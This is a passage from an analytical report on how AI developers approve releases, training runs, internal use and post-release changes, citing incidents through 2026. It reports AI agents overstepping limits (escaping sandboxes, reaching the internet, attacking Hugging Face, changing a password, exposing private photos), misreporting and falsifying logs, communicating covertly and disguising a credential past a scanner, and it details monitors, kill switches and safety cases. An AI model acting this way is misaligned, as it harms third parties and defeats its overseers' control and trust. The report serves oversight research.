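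Two of OpenAI's rules could have applied here. One was its promise, made after the sycophantic update of April 2025, to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. The other was the Safeguards Report, since a model's record of ignoring limits would weaken the report's case that OpenAI had guarded against harm by a misaligned model. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" but gave no figure, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell or whether either rule required OpenAI to stop the release. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, but OpenAI has not made clear who made the final decision.

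OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks, and customers dislike agents that give up. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will sometimes exceed a limit that someone set on purpose. If OpenAI had judged the model mainly on how much work it completed, it might well have released it.

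However, an agent that misreports its own work is also a bad product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the decision was in the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also lost little by skipping the release. GPT‑6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI planned to find the cause of the faults and train the same base model further, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The announcement came on the eve of DevDay, the company's conference for developers. Reece (2026), a blogger, made the plausible guess in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* that OpenAI had coordinated the story so that nobody would expect the model there.

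Safety and commercial motives both favoured scrapping GPT‑6.1 Astra, so we cannot tell from this episode which OpenAI would put first if they conflicted. But OpenAI's safety staff found a fault before launch and the company acted on it, which had not happened with the sycophantic update of 2025. The replacement, GPT‑6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was also at the Critical level for cybersecurity and was the first model OpenAI had released publicly at the High level for AI self-improvement. The best way to judge what the delay achieved would be to compare the two models on the tests that GPT‑6.1 Astra failed.

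### Meta's delay, and how it ended

Meta postponed the release of Muse for months and then, by some accounts, hurried it. Muse is an AI agent that can send emails, make payments and book travel through a person's own apps, though some reports call it a model. Meta's Frontier AI Framework is meant to prevent disasters and barely covers problems such as an agent mishandling someone's photographs. Muse had to pass an ordinary product review instead.

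Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the company put off the release in April 2026 to make Muse more secure. He said the extra work allowed it to "hit the minimum bar", according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails* reports that this bar covered safety, security, privacy and performance, among other things. Shah did not say in these reports how Meta measured any of them.

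The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* gives a different account of how the delay ended. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, met Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, who ran AI products, to discuss a popular rival agent from a startup with 14 employees. Three people who knew about the meeting said Zuckerberg declared Muse ready despite the risks because he feared losing ground. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew about problems in recent tests, including one where Muse changed a user's password without permission. Muse came out on 8 September. That week, employees reported that it had bypassed its own restrictions and exposed someone's private photos.

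A Meta spokesperson denied that the rival had prompted the release and pointed to the months of delay. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a post in which Zuckerberg made a similar point, presenting the delay as an example of a company choosing to act responsibly. Both accounts could be true, since Meta may have spent the spring and summer fixing real faults, and Zuckerberg may then have decided that the remaining ones mattered less than the competition. The anonymous sources gave more detail about the meeting than Meta did, but they may have had their own reasons for describing it as they did.

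The problems continued after the launch. *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in November, draws on more than two dozen internal posts about things Muse had done unasked. One employee received two bank balances that were not his. Another received a reminder about a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that she had never connected to Muse. Meta called these "isolated incidents" and said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, which it had already fixed. That may explain the bank balances but not the Signal message, because Reuters reproduced the access with help from Signal's staff and an outside research institute. A Meta employee had found that Muse was set by default to read notifications on Android phones. A privacy review before launch should have caught this setting, since it could be found without the agent doing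 anything unusual.

### A joint board that Microsoft bypassed

Zuckerberg had the authority to release Muse, whether or not his judgement was sound. The complaints about GPT‑4 are more basic, because they are about people going ahead, or trying to, without a required approval.

Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, was building products on OpenAI's models, and the two companies had set up a Deployment Safety Board to review major releases. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT‑4, without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode in Kevin Roose's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (The New York Times, June 2024). He said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests.

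Kokotajlo was partly repeating what colleagues had told him, and Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT‑4 and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. A company has little reason to admit this unless it is true, so the case is among the best-supported examples of an AI company skipping an approval step.

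OpenAI's directors found out about the Indian test by accident. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that an employee told one of them about it after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. She also describes a meeting where Altman said the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT‑4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. This is a small argument for keeping written records of sign-off, because without them Toner would have had only Altman's word.

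The dispute over GPT‑4 Turbo, a faster version that OpenAI launched in November 2023, is about whether the model had to go through the joint board at all. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said it did not. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman this. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included the exchange in a memo to the independent directors shortly before they dismissed Altman that November. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that most of the memo's screenshots had come from Murati. Hagey's book and the memo are therefore not independent sources.

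Altman may have misunderstood the lawyer, and it is unclear from the exchange whether the joint board eventually reviewed GPT‑4 Turbo. OpenAI responded to the wider criticism by saying that an outside law firm had investigated the dismissal and that concerns about product safety had not caused it. This response concerned the directors' motives and did not address the joint board. Murati could check a claim that would have removed the review requirement because she knew which lawyer to ask and was senior enough to do so. A more junior employee would probably have taken the chief executive's word for it.

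### Tests that had to finish by launch day

A company can also weaken an approval process by rushing every step. OpenAI launched GPT‑4o on 13 May 2024, when its Preparedness Framework was five months old. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to finish the new tests in about a week to meet the launch date, and that the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing was complete. "We basically failed at the process", one person told the paper. A member of the testing team said there had been enough time to complete the tests, but agreed that the schedule had been squeezed. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

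The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testers had nine days and no time to double-check their work. Its sources said an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's internal standard for persuasiveness. In August 2024 OpenAI published its assessment, which rated persuasion Medium. The framework allowed release at that level, so a slower test might not have changed the decision. But nobody could have known that in May, and the approver in effect relied on the rushed tests being right.

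In 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups now had days to assess models, while testers had been given months for GPT‑4. One person who had tested GPT‑4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI planned to give some testers less than a week with its reasoning model o3. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model rather than the final one. OpenAI replied that its automated tests had made the process more efficient, and that the versions it tested were essentially identical to those it released.

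The argument about automation is partly right, since a set of questions that once took a team a month to mark may now take an afternoon. But automation saves little time when testers don't yet know what to look for, as was probably the case with the discovery two months into testing GPT‑4. The number of days is therefore only a rough guide to the quality of a review. It would be more useful to know whether anyone could have moved the launch date if the testers had asked for another week. The party invitations suggest that this would have been difficult for GPT‑4o.

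### When the reviewers approved the harm

In August 2025, Reuters obtained Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages defining for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations, give false medical information, and help a user argue that black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards.

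Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and said that the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. Yet several departments had approved the document. If the examples contradicted company policy, those departments either missed the contradiction or noticed it and approved the document anyway. Given the document's length, it is quite possible that they missed it, since each department may have read the parts that concerned it and trusted the others to read the rest.

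Greenbot's *Meta under fire for AI chatbots impersonating Taylor Swift and celebrities* recounts another controversy from that month. A Reuters investigation found that a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had personally built at least three chatbots imitating celebrities, including two of Taylor Swift. The chatbots broke the company's rules against impersonation and sexual content, and Meta blamed poor enforcement. Better enforcement might have prevented these chatbots, but enforcing the content standards more closely would have made matters worse, because staff who followed those standards would have approved the conversations that caused the outcry.

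### How far publicised stops can be trusted

The number of stops a company announces doesn't reliably show how strict its review is. A company that announces three in a year may have stricter review than one that announces none, or it may have worse models or publicize more of its stops. To compare companies, we would need to know how many releases each one reviewed, how many had serious faults and how many of the faulty ones passed review. Companies don't publish those numbers, and the last is difficult even for them to know.

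Some stops are barely visible to the public. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model, which it has never named, after the model played a key part in the attack on Hugging Face. The public knows of this model only because the attack became news. Companies stop other releases for mixed reasons. In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely halted a sexually explicit version of ChatGPT, saying it first wanted to study the effects of intimate conversations with AI. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) described the project as another "side quest" that the company had shelved. A company might make the same decision and give the same explanation whether it wanted to save money or was worried about its users.

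Stopping a release is better evidence that an approval process works if the company set the criterion beforehand and lost something by applying it. On that basis, Astra is the most persuasive recent case. OpenAI had published its definition of Critical more than a year earlier, and it delayed a flagship model and restricted what most customers could do with it. Meta probably lost months in a contested market by delaying Muse, but its criterion was internal and the chief executive reportedly decided when Muse had met it. The abandoned release of GPT‑6.1 Astra falls between the two, because the model had specific faults but OpenAI gave up little by waiting.

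The record of failures is also skewed toward companies whose former employees speak publicly. OpenAI has had many such employees, and a lawsuit put its executives under oath. xAI and Google hardly appear in these disputes, perhaps because their gates work well, or perhaps only because fewer people have described them.

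## Approval before training continues and before staff use a model

Approval at public release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while engineers train it, testers probe it or employees use it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports several reasons OpenAI has given for controlling models tightly at the research stage. A research model has not yet had the safety training and review required for release. Researchers may also run it on a scale that few customers would, as when OpenAI had 10,000 agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A training run also involves too many actions for anyone to look at each one.

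A model may be most dangerous during the tests meant to show whether it is safe to release, because testers weaken or remove its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a mild example of harm caused by a model before any customer had access to it. The company was internally testing a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff gave it the task from a public contest, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's messaging service. The contest's own instructions were to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted its results publicly. OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in theirs.

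### What the frameworks covered

The Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft dealt only with deployment. OpenAI said in 2023 that the board did not focus on earlier questions, such as whether to train a model of a given size. Later frontier safety frameworks also covered development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, lists promises to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before the developer has safeguards for it. Some developers also promised to test models during training. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Google DeepMind promised that internal councils would approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold.

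These promises mostly took effect when a test showed that a model had reached a set level of a particular capability. OpenAI's list of capabilities left out the ones that would matter most in July 2026, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI classed both as research categories, which did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. A model could therefore become very good at both without reaching any threshold that would delay its training.

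Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, points out another gap. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level but did not specify them, because OpenAI intended to update the document before any model reached that level. OpenAI had not updated it when it rated Astra as Critical. The group also notes that the company's newer Frontier Governance Framework mostly covers models for external use.

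OpenAI's framework treated testing as a way to gather evidence for an approval. Apparently it did not require anyone to approve the tests themselves.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the incident that followed was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. To see how far the models could go, staff had switched off the safeguards normally built into OpenAI's commercial products. Staff relied on a sandbox to contain the models, Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

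No published rule clearly required anyone to approve this work. There was no release to review, and the requirement for safeguards during development applied only to models that OpenAI had already judged to be at the Critical level. These tests were part of how OpenAI would make that judgment. The framework did cover internal agents that were a substantial advance on earlier ones, and OpenAI could perhaps have treated the prototype as one, but it is unclear whether anyone considered this.

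OpenAI did have software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated this monitoring on staff use and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The monitors did not run on these evaluations. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had therefore decided where to monitor using an estimate of the model's abilities that the evaluations were supposed to check.

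The agents were meant to work separately, but from 12 May they were leaving messages for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed, but the evaluations continued. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe the systems around them, so strange traffic is easy to dismiss. Nobody seems to have decided in advance that the test had to end if an agent reached the internet. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, reports that the leaders who handled an outage in July either did not know about the May activity or did not know what it meant.

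OpenAI had another chance on 27 June, when a security tool alerted it to suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The responders traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required", Not For Private Gain reports. This was a worse failure than the one in May, because people had connected the activity to the test and considered stopping it. The test itself was the danger, but the responders may have found the connection reassuring, because a security team that traces suspicious activity to its own company's test can usually rule out an intruder and close the case.

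On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. It resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. Requiring approval before resuming would have caused the least disruption at this point, because the work had already stopped. A reviewer who asked why the service had crashed might have learned what the agents were using it for. The agents soon found another way to communicate, and about 700 of roughly 1,200 went on to attack Hugging Face, carrying out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

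It is also unclear who could have ordered the test stopped. The responders in June gave advice, which suggests that someone else had the authority to decide, perhaps the team running the evaluation. If so, the people who most wanted the test's results would have decided whether to stop it. The Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the incident, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

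According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's testing environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' live systems. That rate is low, but a developer that tests on this scale will keep running into such cases. Anthropic seems to have looked for them only because a competitor had an accident. A company that hires outsiders to run its tests would also need to check their environment before it approves the work, since its own security does not cover it.

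### The pauses of August and September

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI suspended research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools to reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the suspended jobs one at a time and decided which could safely resume. In effect, the company created an approval process for research during an emergency. Many jobs involving Astra were still waiting in mid-August, when OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first.

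On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. The company extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol use tools. It estimated that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

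OpenAI also changed who could stop a run. If the monitoring software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it now alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a large improvement on June, when responders had to show that a stop was necessary.

On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements began, an agent in training got round the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person soon responded, but OpenAI did not stop the run for about another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. It is unclear whether the alert counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary. If it did, OpenAI let the run continue for well over an hour longer than the August rule allowed. Otherwise, the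 rule was too narrow, because an unauthorised internet connection had made the July attack possible.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, while staff investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

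Both pauses came after a model had reached outside systems, so they are good evidence that OpenAI will stop valuable work after an accident, but weaker evidence that its procedures can prevent one. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. In August, at least, each job had to meet new security requirements before it could resume, though OpenAI was still writing them while the jobs were paused.

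*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The same article, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first phase of training, by six weeks for new frontier models. Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any security incident. We can't infer from the delay whether a bad test result would hold up training at Anthropic.

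### What a safety case for training contains

In late September, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding in advance whether a training run is safe enough. They require the team that wants to run frontier reinforcement learning to write a safety case first.

A safety case applies only to "a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). An argument that a model is safe in a sandbox without internet access gives little reason to think the same model is safe on an employee's computer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) separates development, which includes training and fine-tuning, from deployment, which includes applying a system to real-world tasks. By that definition, a company deploys a model as soon as its own staff use it for real-world tasks.

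For a training run, the team argues roughly that training will not teach the model to misbehave, that the model could not get out if it did, and that someone would notice and stop it in time. Each claim needs evidence. For the first, the team reviews the training tasks for ones that reward cheating, and measures how the model behaves. It must also check whether the model can tell that it is being tested. Work may not go ahead if the results exceed set limits. For the second, OpenAI recommends using versions of the model from partway through training to attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For the third, the team needs live monitoring and records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. Unalterable records matter because the July agents had falsified their own logs.

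The document should also include objections. According to thezvi's summary of the operational part of the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, these should take the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. This makes it easier for a junior employee to object, since the purpose of the exercise is to find problems. The team must then describe the residual risk, how it would pause the run or return to an earlier version of the model, and who must hear about incidents as they become more serious.

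Several senior managers read the safety case, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. On paper, then, more people at OpenAI can block a training run than a release, because the chief executive decides on releases and the Safety Advisory Group only advises. The research managers are also accountable for the quality of the case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI suggests including both in their performance reviews. This gives them a personal reason to care about safety, although their reviews presumably also depend on whether the model turns out well.

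All the named approvers are senior managers of the company that wants to train the model. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that no single level holds all the power to refuse. That would have helped in May, when the people who had noticed something were not in charge. But more vetoes would also mean more false alarms, and delaying a training run that uses thousands of chips is expensive.

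### What would make a safety case fail

A safety case fails before a run starts if an approver finds a gap in the argument or thinks the evidence is too weak. It can also fail later, if an event contradicts one of its claims. The second kind of failure is probably more useful, because it gives staff a reason to stop without having to prove that a disaster is likely.

Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case for the cyber evaluations in early May. The testers had removed the usual safeguards and the monitors were not running, so the argument would have rested almost entirely on the sandbox. Once agents reached the internet later that month, the argument would have been wrong. The team that noticed the traffic would have needed to know only that the evaluation's approval depended on the agents staying offline, not how serious the traffic was. For this to work, OpenAI would have to make sure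 that the people watching a run have read its safety case.

The guidelines also say that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This rule would have made no difference on 20 September, when someone responded within minutes and the run continued anyway. OpenAI has since gone further on that problem, and its software now automatically stops a training job and calls in the security team if it detects that the model has reached the internet.

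thezvi has two more basic criticisms. He worries that a safety case lists risks one by one, so a sufficiently capable model may do something that is not on the list. He would also count any attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up. This second suggestion seems right. A blocked attempt shows that the claim about the model's behaviour is false, and the company then depends on the remaining safeguards more than its approvers thought. Waiting for an attempt to succeed would throw away the cheapest warnings.

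Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and tries to minimise incidents, when it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. No engineer could give an absolute guarantee, so OpenAI would have to stop training frontier models if it took the demand literally. But Heelan is right that the burden of proof matters. An approver will often see evidence that is encouraging but inconclusive, and a safety case is a constraint only if the approver refuses approval in such cases.

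The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. However, Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November the company required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Three senior managers could hardly read a separate document for each of these jobs, so presumably one safety case covers many similar jobs. Someone must then decide whether a new job fits an existing safety case, and people in a hurry will be tempted to say that it does, as with routine changes to ordinary software.

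### Stopping a research job

OpenAI enforces the requirement through Control Room, the system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Each job a researcher starts receives an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. A person or a monitoring system can stop the job by cancelling its number, after which Control Room refuses all the job's requests.

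This design has some advantages over asking each team to build its own off switch. Research code changes constantly, and a mistake in it could disable a switch built into it. Far fewer programs run the models, and every job must go through them. The researcher's code may keep running after a stop, but it gets nothing more from the model. If Control Room fails, no frontier research job can get any output until it is working again. OpenAI also checks for models running outside the system, which would otherwise be an obvious way around it.

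The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking every request from scratch. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero, but the time people take to decide matters far more. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run in September, roughly 250 times as long. The agents in the July attack carried out about 17,000 actions. At an even pace over two days, they would have carried out three or four in 35 seconds and nearly 900 in two and a half hours. The actions probably came in bursts, so the real numbers could be much higher or lower.

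A monitoring system that can cancel jobs automatically avoids the delay of waiting for a person, but it may stop sound work. Researchers who lose a day's work to a false alarm may press for a less sensitive monitor. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs or how many of those stops were mistaken. Without those figures, outsiders can judge the system's design but not how well it works in practice.

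When OpenAI replayed the July incident, its newer monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today. It took 15 minutes in September, but either alert would have come early enough to prevent the attack if someone had acted on it.

### The gate before employees use a model

The safety reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November 2026 separate research, internal deployment and external deployment, so there are two gates, one before internal deployment and one before external deployment. The safety case covers the earlier decision of whether to train the model at all.

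Internal deployment greatly increases risk, because a mistake could then directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its models. Before allowing it, the company tests the model's alignment and its monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can spot bad behaviour from what the model writes and does. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' real work with Codex and check how the new model behaves.

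Testers can't foresee everything, so OpenAI keeps several safeguards running after it approves a model for internal use. It monitors all internal use of frontier models and applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it applies to customers. By default, employees who use Codex must also run a program that assesses risky actions and refers them back to the user, who may not read all of the agent's work.

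The long-running model that posted its results in public shows why such safeguards are necessary. It had passed OpenAI's existing checks, but when a small group of employees used it, it did things those checks had not covered. In one case it disguised a password-like credential to get it past a scanner. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and added a monitor that looks at a whole session instead of single actions. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

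OpenAI's handling of staff access is one of the better examples of internal approval working. It started with few users, monitored use, withdrew access when problems appeared and changed its tests before restoring it. OpenAI published its account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That claim covered employees' use of the model, but in the same period agents in the cyber evaluations had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI controlled staff use much better than it controlled testing, even though the models under test had fewer safeguards.

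The table shows what OpenAI now requires at each step, combining its September guidelines, its November post and the 2025 Preparedness Framework.

| Decision | What OpenAI requires first | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Run frontier reinforcement learning | A safety case | The research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist |
| Give a model to employees | A safety review, with tests of alignment and monitorability | Unclear |
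| Release a model | A safety review, plus the reports that the Preparedness Framework requires | The chief executive or a delegate, and the board |

The middle row is the least clear, because OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. As written, "may" applies to both, so the committee's oversight could be optional too. 日本時事新聞 reported instead that the SAG sometimes reviews these decisions and the committee oversees them. Under either reading, it is unclear who conducts the safety review when the SAG does not, who decides whether to involve the SAG, and whether employees can start using a model while it deliberates.

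The Preparedness Framework may cover part of this, since the SAG must review internal agents that are a substantial advance on earlier ones. A smaller advance could reach employees without SAG review. That may be sensible, since a company that gives staff new versions every few weeks can't convene its senior reviewers each time. But someone has to judge whether an advance is small, and in July OpenAI had underestimated the relevant model.

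The SAG has a firmer role after an incident. Any employee can propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and the SAG decides if colleagues disagree. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors to examine models during training and internal use.

Anthropic's arrangements leave a similar gap. Its Risk Reports appear only every three to six months, so employees could be using a riskier internal model well before the report that covers it comes out. The Responsible Scaling Officer could presumably stop them, if Anthropic counts internal use among the "relevant" deployment decisions that the officer approves.

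## Requests to change a model already in use

AI companies keep changing a model after they release it. Staff rewrite its instructions, train it further, adjust its filters and connect it to new services, often while millions of people are using it. Any of these changes can alter the model's behaviour as much as a new release would, but they usually get less scrutiny.

### What a company can change

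The system prompt is the quickest thing to change, because an edit takes effect as soon as the company's software loads it, without any retraining. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, says a single sentence "can fundamentally change" a chatbot's responses (quoted in Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

Further training changes the weights, and nobody can tell what the model has learned by inspecting them. Loosening a filter can expose behaviour the model was already capable of. New tools and access change what the model can do without changing its weights. For example, a chatbot that could only draft an email can send one once engineers connect it to a mailbox. A company can also publish the weights, or replace them with a version that is cheaper to run, either by storing each number less precisely (quantising) or by training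 a smaller model to imitate the larger one (distilling).

The times in this table are approximate.

| Change | Time to take effect | How a reviewer can check it | How the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes | Read the old and new text, then compare the answers | Restore the old text |
| Further training | Days or weeks | Test the new version | Return to the earlier version |
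| Filters | Minutes to days | Compare what the old and new filters block | Restore the old filter |
| Tools and access | Minutes to days | List the new permissions and test how the model uses them | Withdraw access, though emails and payments already sent may stand |
| Cheaper or published weights | Hours to days | Test the new version against the original | Swap the original back in; publication is permanent |

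### One request from proposal to reversal

Suppose an engineer wants to add a sentence to a chatbot's system prompt asking for short answers, because users have complained about long ones. The engineer files a change request with the old and new text, the reason, the possible side effects and how to undo the change.

A colleague who had no part in writing the sentence reviews it and might notice that a shorter answer about medicines could leave out a warning, or that the chatbot might stop giving a helpline number to someone who mentions suicide. The engineer then runs the same few thousand questions through the chatbot with and without the new sentence. If the medical answers get worse, the engineer adds an exception for them and repeats the test. The person with the right to decide how the chatbot behaves then approves the exact wording, and any later edit needs a new approval.

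The company then releases the change in stages, perhaps to 1 per cent of users, then 10 per cent, then everyone. It decides beforehand which results would stop the rollout. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and 1 per cent of that is 5 million. The company must observe about 30,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000, and someone has to recognise the fault when it appears.

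If a result crosses one of the limits, the engineer on duty restores the old prompt without waiting for a meeting, since the old prompt has already passed review. Otherwise the company closes the request and uses the new prompt as the baseline for the next request.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a procedure of this kind for models at the High level. Staff must authorise, document, test and approve all modifications to systems, applications and infrastructure before deployment, keep records of them, and be able to reverse them. Changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review". "Should" leaves some room for exceptions, and the framework does not define critical infrastructure. The rule appears among the security controls, so OpenAI probably had servers and networks in mind. An employee could reasonably think that a system prompt, which may be a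 short text file, is not infrastructure.

### Which changes trigger a safety review

Approving a change request is a smaller step than repeating a model's pre-release safety review. Under the Preparedness Framework, an update needs another safety review if it could plausibly bring the model to a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report covers the associated risks. Significant new features can also require another review.

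Most other changes count as routine. If OpenAI has found that a model is below the High level, versions that it fine-tunes, distils or quantises from that model ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that they are significantly more capable. This avoids repeated testing, but a significant increase in capability may go unnoticed if nobody tests the new version.

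The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 may not fill this gap, because updating a model that is already public does not move it to a new stage. It is unclear whether OpenAI would require another review for such an update.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a separate rule for models covered by the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI must update its report on a model if something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk, such as further training that changes the model's capabilities, a riskier connection to OpenAI's own systems, or a serious incident. Every six months, it also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can decide not to update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer. When OpenAI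 releases an updated model, it may run lighter tests to see whether more testing is needed.

These rules depend on someone judging that a change is "significant" or "material", so a run of small changes can escape review. Suppose a company reviews any update that raises a model's score on a dangerous-capability test by at least 10 per cent. It releases ten updates, each scoring 3 per cent higher than the last. None triggers a review, but the tenth scores 34 per cent higher than the original model. If the company had compared each update with the last version it fully reviewed, the fourth would have triggered a review. The Frontier Governance Framework comes close to this, because it measures change since the last update to the report. The Preparedness Framework's wording on "incremental updates" does not specify a baseline.

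Small changes can also interact. Ten adjustments have 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, and no company will test them all. A company can test the final combination, as OpenAI did in April 2025, but this helps only if the tests measure whatever has gone wrong.

OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework may settle some questions about requests to change a model already in use. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also promised stronger safeguards when it scales up post-training, but it was describing how it develops models, so the promise may not cover updates.

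### The GPT‑4o update

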